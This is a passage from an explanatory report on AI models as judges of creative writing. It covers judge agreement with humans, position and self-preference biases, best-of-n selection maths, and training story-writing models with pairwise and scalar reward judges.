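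Position bias can considerably lower a judge's agreement with the annotators. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with them on only 58% of pairs overall, but on 72% of the pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order. A developer could keep only these consistent verdicts, but would have to run the model twice on every pair and would get no answer for 62% of them. The consistent verdicts also probably come from easier pairs, so the model might not reach 72% on the others even without the bias. Position bias explains very little of Kimi-K2.6's disagreement with the annotators. Its verdict rarely changed with the order, yet it agreed with them only 57% of the time.

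On these pairs, the judges were no less accurate when the texts were longer, and some were more accurate. Chen and colleagues, however, found research reports whose length and polish misled the judge. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), but only a few sentences addressed that problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

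### Judges that make the same mistakes

Three independent judges that are each right 65% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 72% of the time. But if all three make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of agreement for scientific literature reviews. In the study, 105 people with experience writing AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. Two language models made the same kind of comparisons.

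| Question | AI judge and expert | Two experts | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The two AI judges agreed with each other much more often than either agreed with the experts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text. They also write that experts agreed more than the judges did on structure and research suggestions, but their figures show the opposite. On research suggestions, experts agreed with each other less often than a judge agreed with an expert, so the judge's low score there is weak evidence that it judged badly.

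The evidence against the judge is much stronger on overall usefulness, where experts agreed with each other 86% of the time and the judge matched them only 61%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gave the judge half a mark whenever the experts had no preference. But the experts also ranked human-written drafts first among ten sources, while the judge ranked them eighth. This may be partly because AI judges prefer AI text.

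In all seven of their sets of graded marks, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On the questions where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The median of several judges' marks was never significantly better than the best single judge's marks.

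Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes on items marked by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. A larger panel might have agreed with the judges on some of these.

### Agreeing on qualities, disagreeing on priorities

Two editors might agree that one story is more original and the other more polished, but disagree about which to publish. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges disagree in this way in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly answers to general requests, and asked which was better overall. Separately, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail.

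Two judges agreed on the overall winner 74.0% of the time and on how the texts compared on individual attributes 88.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues also selected the pairs of texts that most divided the judges. On those pairs, overall agreement fell to 49.8%, as expected given the selection, but agreement on attributes fell only to 84.3%. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 who gave a consistent answer about insight all found the first more insightful.

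Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gives to each attribute. Their model is

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ...)

Here d is 1 if the judge finds more of an attribute in A and −1 if it finds more in B, w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose two judges both find story A more original and story B more polished, and b is zero for both. The judge with a weight of 2 on originality and 1 on polish has a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so it prefers A with probability 0.73. The judge with those weights reversed prefers A with probability 0.27.

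The estimated weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed nearly the same when the researchers estimated them from the other half of that judge's verdicts. So at least part of the disagreement reflects stable priorities rather than noise.

Average agreement on attributes is high partly because some of them are easy to judge. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Agreement about which story is more moving could be just as low.

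An AI judge's priorities are at least easy to adjust. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on attributes but learned new weights for them from the preferences recorded in each dataset. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out test pairs, and all 21 judges improved. In three datasets they examined more closely, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled pairs. A magazine with a few hundred comparisons from its own readers might be able to adapt an AI judge in the same way, though nobody has shown this for fiction.

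Examples can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave their judge experts' past decisions on similar reviews, along with research suggestions from human drafts, the correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The judge could apparently apply the experts' standards once it had this information.

### What a mark is measured against

An AI judge can also misapply a rating scale. In a set of essays by English learners that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human raters gave marks of 4 or 5, the top two levels, 36.3% of the time. Jev and the three language models did so at most 4.2% of the time. Their marks exactly matched the human label 13% to 30% of the time, while an individual human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time.

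Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they describe this explanation as exploratory. One such convention could be which group of writers the raters compared an essay with. The top level for grammar refers to native-like English. A judge that takes this literally will almost never give a learner the top level, while a rater who has read hundreds of learners' essays may give it to the best of them. The essay doesn't show which group the rater had in mind.

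Other explanations are possible. Nearly half of the human labels fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up, which made the judges look harsher. The best version of Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, matched the human label 51% of the time. The researchers could not explain why it did so much better than the others.

The mark a story gets depends on what it is compared with. A story that deserves 9 out of 10 in a school competition might get 4 from a literary magazine. Asking a judge to compare two stories avoids this problem, because a judge that marks everything too low can still put the better one first. But the comparison doesn't show whether the better story is good enough to print, which a publisher with 50 weak manuscripts also needs to know.

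## Do language models judge writing better than they produce it?

If a language model could tell its good stories from its bad ones, it could improve its output by writing several drafts and keeping the best. The benchmarks in the previous section don't show whether a model can do this, because they test only judging. The two abilities are also hard to compare because they have no common unit. Suppose a model picks the story readers prefer in 60% of pairs, and readers prefer its own stories to a human author's 40% of the time. We can't conclude that it judges better than it writes, since the first figure depends on how different the paired stories are and the second on how good the author is.

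### What a judge adds to a writer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid this problem by measuring how much a judge improves what a writer produces. The judge gives each text a weight w, for example 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. If f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is average true quality, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f's texts, weighted by g) − J(f's texts)

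When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can improve its output by judging it.

Suppose half of a model's stories are good and half are bad. As a judge, the model keeps 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, so it is right only 55% of the time. Out of 100 stories, it keeps 30 good ones and 25 bad ones. The share of good stories rises from 50% in the original set to 54.5% among the stories it keeps.

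For a single prompt, the definition works out to

gap = covariance of weight and quality / average weight

The gap is therefore positive whenever the judge's weights correlate positively with true quality, even weakly, so a poor judge can still help. If the correlation is negative, the judge makes the output worse, but Song and colleagues note that a developer with a few texts of known quality could detect this and reverse the weights.

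They measured the gap mainly on mathematics problems, with 128 answers from each model to each problem. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a zero or negative gap with nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. A model that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one percentage point, so they also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

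The gap widened with a better judge and narrowed with a better writer, when the other model stayed the same. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and found a likely reason, which is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. In one case, filtering answers with the same judge removed about three quarters of the performance difference between a small model and a larger one. Stories may follow the same pattern, since a clumsy plot is easier to spot than a competent but forgettable one, though these experiments covered only tasks with a right answer.

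### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

The campaign that made ten advertisements and aired its judge's favourite was using best-of-n selection, with n equal to 10. To see where the formula for its gain comes from, measure the judge's score s and the true quality q in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is the part of quality that the judge's score doesn't reflect. Choosing by s has no effect on e, which still averages zero, so the expected gain in quality is ρ × m standard deviations. As before, m is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, and it is about 1.77 when n is 16.

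Under the same assumptions, the judge picks the better of two random drafts with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives the second column below.

| Correlation ρ | Picks the better of two drafts | Gain from 4 drafts | Gain from 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 |

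A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality would look mediocre on a benchmark, since it ranks two pairs in five incorrectly. But using it to choose from 16 drafts improves quality by about 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move from an average draft to one better than about 70% of the model's drafts. If the correlation is zero, using the judge doesn't improve quality, no matter how many drafts there are.

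The AI judges in Ying and colleagues' benchmark averaged 53.9% accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 and a gain from selection of about 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate may be too high because the benchmark left out pairs with similar scores, and one model's drafts may be much closer in quality. Errors in the annotators' labels, however, lower the estimate. Selection can help little in practice. In a test by Fein and colleagues, readers only narrowly preferred the best of 64 stories to the worst. The formula also assumes that the correlation holds among the highest scores, which a later section questions.

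Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, split the gain from choosing between two drafts into two factors:

gap = average difference in quality × judge's skill

Skill here means how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with each pair weighted by how much its drafts differ in quality. If the drafts in a pair differ by 10 points on average and the judge is right 60% of the time regardless of the size of the difference, using the judge's choice instead of choosing at random gains an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. The gain is zero if the drafts are all equally good or if the judge's correct and incorrect choices cancel out.

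Because choices between drafts that differ more in quality carry more weight, a judge that is usually right can still lower quality. Suppose there are ten pairs of drafts, eight of which differ by one point and two by ten points. A judge that spots typos well but rates clichés highly might get the eight close pairs right and the other two wrong. Compared with choosing at random, each right choice gains half a point and each wrong one loses five. The judge is right 80% of the time but lowers average quality by 0.6 points.

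A positive gap shows that judging is useful to the writer, but it doesn't show whether a model judges better than it writes. Motwani and colleagues treat it as evidence that a model recognises a good story more easily than it writes one, yet a superb novelist who can barely rank her own drafts would also have a positive gap. A critic with perfect taste would have a gap of zero if his own drafts were all equally bad. For training, whether judging is useful to the writer matters more than which ability is stronger.

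### Comparing models with people

One way to rank models' ability to judge writing against their ability to produce it is to compare them with people at both tasks. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models learn to produce text more readily than they learn to understand it, whereas people usually find producing it harder. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways.

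In the selective test, a model wrote an answer, such as the next line of a dialogue or a summary of an article, and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. The model then had to pick the right answer to the same kind of question from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them, and both models did so on seven. The models had particular trouble when the wrong answers contained only subtle errors. When choosing summaries, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time with easy alternatives and 19% with hard ones, while people remained accurate.

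In the interrogative test, the models answered questions about text they had just written, and people answered such questions more accurately. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. *The Generative AI Paradox* suggests that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, but rewards understanding only where it helps the model reproduce text.

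Neither test involved choosing the better of two good texts. The experiments came closest to measuring literary quality when crowd workers said whether they preferred GPT-4's answers or people's. The workers often preferred GPT-4's, partly because they were longer and more elegantly written, but nobody asked GPT-4 to predict those preferences. The models are also more than three years old. The result is best read as an early demonstration that a model can write at a human level even if it can't judge writing at that level.

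### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

Research on factual knowledge has found an advantage in the other direction. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for example, that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right.

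The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough training, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced the original cure with a new one, the models named the new cure but accepted both as correct.

GPT 5.4, a commercial model, showed a similar gap on real facts. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. But guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores, so even for facts, which ability looks stronger can depend on how one corrects for guessing. Subtracting 50 points for guessing, as Davidson and colleagues do in their measure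 of verification, leaves 34 points, which is less than the model's 50% for recall. Rescaling the 84% so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as kappa does, gives 0.68, which is more than the 50% for recall.

These results are compatible with those from 2023, since a model can verify more facts than it can recall and still be worse than people at picking out a correct answer. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgement as a separate case, because its outputs are hard to measure objectively and the ability probably comes from training data too diffuse to trace. Their experiments therefore don't show whether or when a model learns to recognise a good story before it can write one.

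### Jokes written and rated by the same models

There are few direct tests on creative writing. One of the most informative uses *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three models write replies to 200 prompts, half of them images. They took human replies from websites where users vote for the funniest. Four people and the same three models then rated each reply from 0 to 4.

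| Source of reply | People's rating | GPT-4.1's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating | Claude Sonnet 4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
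| Human, from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The models wrote better jokes than the least popular human players and slightly worse ones than average players. They were much further from people at judging jokes. Gemini rated replies taken from an unrelated prompt almost as highly as the funniest relevant ones. Someone who can write a nearly average joke would surely notice that a reply belongs to another prompt, so compared with people, these models seem worse at judging jokes than at writing them.

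Gemini was the best writer of the three models but the worst judge. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with people's, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4.1, the second-best writer, and 0.27 for Claude, the third. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses the term "generation-evaluation consistency" for the correlation between models' rankings as writers and as judges. Here it would be −1, but with only three models, the rankings would be exactly reversed one time in six by chance.

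Even these ratings might be good enough to improve the jokes. If Claude's ratings of its own replies also had a correlation of 0.27 with people's, choosing the best of 16 would raise the replies' average rating from 1.50 to about 1.82, slightly above Gemini's. But the correlation was probably lower among replies of one kind, because the 0.27 covers every type of reply, including deliberately serious ones that the models easily recognised as unfunny. Among the most popular human replies, the correlation between GPT-4.1's ratings and people's was only 0.03, which would make choosing from 16 almost useless.

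### Do judges favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because the text a model prefers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies the bias on open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training.

The three models overrated AI jokes in general, but their average ratings show no sign that any of them favoured its own. All three ranked the AI writers in the same order as people did, and Claude ranked its own jokes last. Sakabe and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as self-preference, because the models rated AI jokes about as highly as the best human ones.

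Some bias may also come from knowing, or being told, who wrote a text. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), verdicts become biased in both directions when a label attributes the text to the judge or to another author. A developer can remove such labels, but a judge might still recognise a familiar style.

Self-preference does less harm when a model chooses among its own drafts than when it compares them with work by other writers. If a judge adds a point to everything it wrote, all its drafts get the extra point and their order stays the same. But if the bonus is larger for drafts more typical of the model's style, the judge would tend to choose the most typical draft, which may be the one readers find most stale.

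### Models choosing among their own stories

Motwani and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several short stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and choose the story that won most often. The chosen stories beat the models' ordinary ones more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

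Another AI judge, GPT-5.2, decided which stories were better. As the previous section noted, GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on only 53% of pairs of texts, and AI judges often agreed with one another more than with people. So the experiment shows that a small model can pick stories that a larger model rates highly, but not that it can pick stories that readers like.

The same paper has indirect evidence that a model's judgements partly match readers' preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using only the original model's comparisons of stories as the reward, and three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. Such a large improvement would be unlikely unless the original model's judgements contained some information about what these annotators liked. Part of that information came from the researchers, though, who gave the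 model 13 written criteria to apply. A simpler test would be to have readers compare the story a model chooses with one picked at random from the same batch.

### Revising and editing

Revision requires more than selection, because the model has to find a weakness and fix it. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B criticised and rewrote its own stories based on Persian proverbs. People compared 40 stories with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 65% of the time. If each pair received one verdict, that would be 26 out of 40, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

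Gemma 3 12B improved its stories much more with criticism from the larger 27B model than with its own. This suggests that its ability to judge limited its revisions more than its ability to write did. However, an AI judge measured the improvement, so the finding needs confirmation from human readers.

In other work, the model that criticises a story also scores the revision. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "writer" model that repeatedly revises a story in response to an "editor" model's criticism. The editor's scores rose most after the first revision and then levelled off, sometimes because a story had already reached 100%. Revisions that follow an editor's advice will usually score higher with that editor, so rising scores are weak evidence that the story improved. The developers of *Fabula* (2026), a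 storytelling assistant, also used an automatic rater in place of human evaluators.

Users often say that models edit better than they draft. Luke Drago, in *The Future of Taste*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "far worse at writing a story than editing my own". He writes his first drafts himself, then asks Claude what he has missed. This is one writer's impression of an old model from 2024, and research on feedback is less favourable. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, cite findings that models' feedback is often generic and hard to act on, and often misses a story's most serious problem. They trained a model to avoid these faults, and it outperformed general-purpose models in human evaluation.

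Drago's experience could arise even if Claude judges writing no better than it produces it. An editor can make many bad suggestions and still be useful, because the author ignores them. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of being good, ten suggestions have an 89% chance of including at least one good one. When the model writes a story itself, nobody filters out its bad choices. If the story depends on ten choices and the model gets each right 80% of the time, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. Much of the difference between Claude's usefulness as an editor and as a writer therefore comes from the author's own judgement.

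Drago may also overestimate how good Claude's advice is. *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, by another writer who finds models' feedback useful, points out that a model can learn to make suggestions that seem reasonable to an author without learning what would help the piece achieve its purpose. To find out whether Claude's suggestions improve his essays, Drago would have to show some readers the version with them and others the version without.

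## How is a model trained to write when there is no answer to check?

Choosing the best of several drafts improves one story but does not change the model that wrote it. To train the model to write better, a developer needs a way to decide which attempts to favour. In mathematics, the developer can compare each attempt with the known answer. For persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues could use measured changes of opinion. Researchers who train models to write stories have instead tried published books, human preferences and written criteria.

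### Copying published authors

The simplest method trains the model on published text, without anyone scoring the model's own writing. The developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each word the author used. If the model gave the author's next word a probability of 0.1, its loss on that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.2 cuts the loss to about 1.6. Human judgement comes earlier, when authors revise their books, publishers select them and the developer decides which ones the model should copy.

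Chakrabarty and colleagues used this method to produce the passages that both trained and general readers preferred to human imitations. But the method failed in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), which fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books. The fine-tuned model's chapters were so repetitive that the researchers cut the worst repetition before showing them to readers, who still preferred the original model's chapters 85% of the time.

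Gurung and Lapata suspect that the model learned the particular chapters too closely (overfitted) and that more data would have helped. But dataset size may not be the only reason for the difference, because Chakrabarty and colleagues also used a much larger model, imitated one author at a time and asked for short passages.

### Predicting the author's next chapter

Gurung and Lapata's main method uses the same books but trains the model only to plan. The planner reads a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It writes a more detailed plan for the next chapter. An unchanged copy of the original model calculates how probable the author's real chapter is with and without the plan. The planner receives a reward if its plan makes the real chapter more probable.

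The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The improvement from a plan is

I = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

The reward is 0 if the improvement I is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. Suppose the real chapter has a perplexity of 20 without a plan. A plan that lowers it to 19.7 gives an improvement of 1.5% and gets a reward of 0.9. A plan that raises it to 20.1 gets a reward of 0. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter very slightly less probable.

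This reward measures how well a plan anticipates what one author did, so a plan for a better chapter that the author never thought of would receive little reward. A vague plan could also help with almost any chapter. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a variant that also uses a randomly chosen other chapter, which would let the reward favour plans that help specifically with the right chapter.

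Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing to compare the resulting chapters, with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The readers preferred chapters written from the trained planner's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time. But the untrained model's plans also helped, so measuring the effect of training requires comparing trained with untrained plans. In that comparison, readers preferred the chapters from trained plans 64.7% of the time. Both percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 17, which suggests that three comparisons in each set were ties. The 64.7% result would then be a split of 11 to 6. If training made no difference, a split at least that wide would occur about a third of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish that training helped.

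Other evidence also suggests that the reward tracks something readers care about. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with readers' choices at 0.33, which is unlikely to be chance. If that correlation held among drafts of the same chapter, it would be strong enough to help select better drafts, but a writer couldn't do this because calculating the improvement requires the real chapter. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the models' versions, which supports using the real chapters as a target.

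### One training step with pairwise comparisons

A developer can also reward a draft for being better than another draft, without using a human-written text as a target. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way at Alibaba, mainly on Chinese writing. Their judge is a generative reward model that reads two texts, writes criteria and a critique, and gives each text a score from 0 to 10. The training algorithm uses only which text scored higher.

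Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper and the model writes five drafts, A to E (Jia and colleagues used groups of 16). The algorithm picks one at random as the reference, say C, and the judge compares each of the others with it.

| Draft | How it opens | Draft's score | Reference's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A letter arrives | 8.1 | 6.4 | +1 |
| B | A storm begins | 5.2 | 6.6 | −1 |
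| C | The keeper dreams | – | – | 0 |
| D | A storm begins | 4.0 | 7.0 | −1 |
| E | A letter arrives | 7.0 | 6.5 | +1 |

Draft E beat the reference narrowly and draft A beat it easily, but both get the same reward. The reference gets 0, as in the version of the method that *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes.

If the algorithm had picked A as the reference, the other four drafts would all have lost, and the comparisons would have shown little about which of them to imitate. Jia and colleagues therefore skip a prompt if the sum of the rewards, ignoring its sign, is more than 0.6 times the number of drafts. For five drafts, the limit is 3. The sum would be −4 with A as the reference but is 0 with C, so the algorithm uses the prompt.

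It then adjusts the model to make the winning drafts more probable and the losing ones less probable. To see how, look only at the choice of opening, and suppose the model began with a 40% chance of a letter, 40% of a storm and 20% of a dream. When the rewards sum to zero, a simple update is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(step size × total reward / number of drafts)

The two drafts with a letter have a total reward of +2. With a step size of 0.5, the letter's 0.4 becomes 0.4 × e^0.2, or 0.489. The storm's total is −2, so its 0.4 becomes 0.327, and the dream stays at 0.2. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 48% for a letter, 32% for a storm and 20% for a dream.

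Real training does this for every token of every draft, in much smaller steps, and limits how much one batch of drafts can change the model. The reward applies to the whole draft, so a clumsy sentence in draft A becomes more probable along with the good ones. Over many prompts this mostly corrects itself, if clumsy sentences appear more often in losing drafts than winning ones.

The same averaging allows a weak judge to train a model. On creative writing, Jia and colleagues' judge matched human preferences only 57.5% of the time. Suppose a certain habit makes a draft better than an otherwise equal one, and the judge picks the better draft in 57.5% of comparisons. The average reward for the habit is then 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15. About 170 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from zero at the 5% level, and a group of 16 drafts provides 15 comparisons for each prompt. Averaging doesn't remove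 consistent biases, such as a preference for long drafts.

### Training the judge

A story has no answer to check, but a judge's verdict can be checked against records of which text people preferred. Li and colleagues used such records to train a judge model for stories with reinforcement learning, then used it to train a writing model.

The researchers say they started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, who gave verdicts without reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs where both of its verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained their own model to imitate the analyses. In the next stage, their model wrote several analyses of each pair and received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. This stage used the remaining human labels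 and pairs on which several commercial models agreed. However, an appendix to the paper attributes the preference data to machine annotation, so it is unclear how much the model learned from screenwriters' judgments.

Li and colleagues also adjusted rewards according to the model's confidence. High-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers counted 1.5 times as much as usual, and high-confidence correct answers half as much, so that training would concentrate on what the model hadn't yet learned.

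The largest judge matched screenwriters' verdicts on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scalar reward models of the same sizes as the judges matched between 51.8% and 54.1%, which is within the range expected from guessing.

The writer was a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on a large collection of stories and on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The judge then compared its drafts with a random reference, as in the lighthouse example. Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts.

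| Trained writer compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same writer trained with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Comparing the writer with its version before reinforcement learning gives good evidence that a judge with 68% accuracy can improve a writer. The lead over Gemini is harder to attribute to the judge, because the writer had also learned from novels.

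### Criteria for each prompt

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first lists what matters for each request. For a wedding blessing, its criteria included emotional depth, brevity and suitability for the occasion. For a long story, they might include a coherent plot. The judge learned from about 43,000 preferences from Fein and colleagues' Reddit benchmark and 6,000 about short Chinese greetings.

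During training, the model writes six drafts for each prompt, and the judge compares each draft with a randomly chosen rival. A win earns +2 and a loss −2. The model also loses 5 points if it writes a long piece without a plan or plans a short one, and up to 5 more if the length is wrong. These penalties can outweigh the judge's verdict. An unplanned long story that beats its rival scores 2 − 5 = −3, which is lower than the −2 for a planned one that loses. The reward directly teaches the model when to plan, although Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent.

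Their largest judge scored 80.7% on the Reddit benchmark. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement with experts, and an appendix describes it as agreement with commercial models. But the paper's scores for three of those models match the ones Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with Reddit's votes, so the 80.7% probably measures that too. If so, the judge did slightly better than Fein and colleagues' scalar model, which scored 78%, although the two judges began from different models. Listing criteria at least didn't prevent the judge from predicting the votes well.

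Automatic judges also measured the improvement in writing. The 8-billion-parameter writer's score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on *WritingBench*, where one model writes criteria for each request and another, specially trained model marks the responses. The judge that trained the writer works in a closely similar way, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that the two judges share.

### Are comparisons better than scores?

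Wei and colleagues argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without something to compare it with, that scores vary with the difficulty of the prompt, and that comparisons are harder to exploit than scores. *Tournament Style RL* makes the related argument that scores for subjective work are noisy. Its method ranks a small set of reference answers of varying quality before training, then compares each new answer with them.

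The argument about marks is weaker than it looks, because the usual training algorithm already compares drafts with one another. It converts a draft's score R into

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

and uses the advantage as the reward. Suppose five drafts score 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Their advantages are about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. If the judge marks every draft on a harder prompt three points lower, the advantages don't change. Scalar reward models usually learn from comparisons as well.

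A better argument for comparing drafts in pairs is that separate scores may be noisy. A judge's standards may shift from one draft to the next, and subtracting the group mean doesn't correct for that. A judge that reads two drafts together can apply the same standard to both. However, Fein and colleagues' scalar model scored stories separately and predicted Reddit votes as well as their best generative model did.

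Both methods can exaggerate small differences. If the five scores were 6.02, 6.01, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.98, dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages as before. With pairwise rewards, a narrow win counts as much as an easy one.

Jia and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training each of two starting models separately with their pairwise judge and with a scalar reward model.

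| Starting model | Reward | In-house score | *WritingBench* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, not yet fine-tuned | No training | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, not yet fine-tuned | Scalar | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-32B, not yet fine-tuned | Pairwise | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Alibaba's fine-tuned writer | No training | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Alibaba's fine-tuned writer | Scalar | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Alibaba's fine-tuned writer | Pairwise | 3.93 | 8.68 |

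Training with the pairwise judge gives a higher in-house score than training with the scalar reward, but a lower *WritingBench* score. Jia and colleagues trust the in-house score, with good reason. When trained with the scalar reward, the model that had not been fine-tuned began to produce gibberish, yet it got the highest *WritingBench* score in the table. But the in-house score also comes from a scalar reward model, trained on human preferences about the test prompts, so the evidence against scalar rewards depends largely on a scalar reward model.

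The human evidence is less decisive. On 166 prompts, people preferred the fine-tuned writer after pairwise training 47 times and before it 13 times, with 106 ties, which is strong evidence that the training helped. They preferred the version with pairwise training to the one trained with scalar rewards 28 times and the reverse 18 times, with 120 ties. Leaving out ties, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 about 18% of the time.

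Even a clear win wouldn't have shown that the form of the reward made the difference, because the two versions differed in other ways too. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 comparisons and the pairwise judge from about 10,000, and each had its own training algorithm. The pairwise judge was also less accurate, agreeing with human preferences on 57.5% of creative writing pairs versus 64.7% for the scalar model. So if pairwise training really did better, it wasn't because the judge predicted preferences better on a fixed test.

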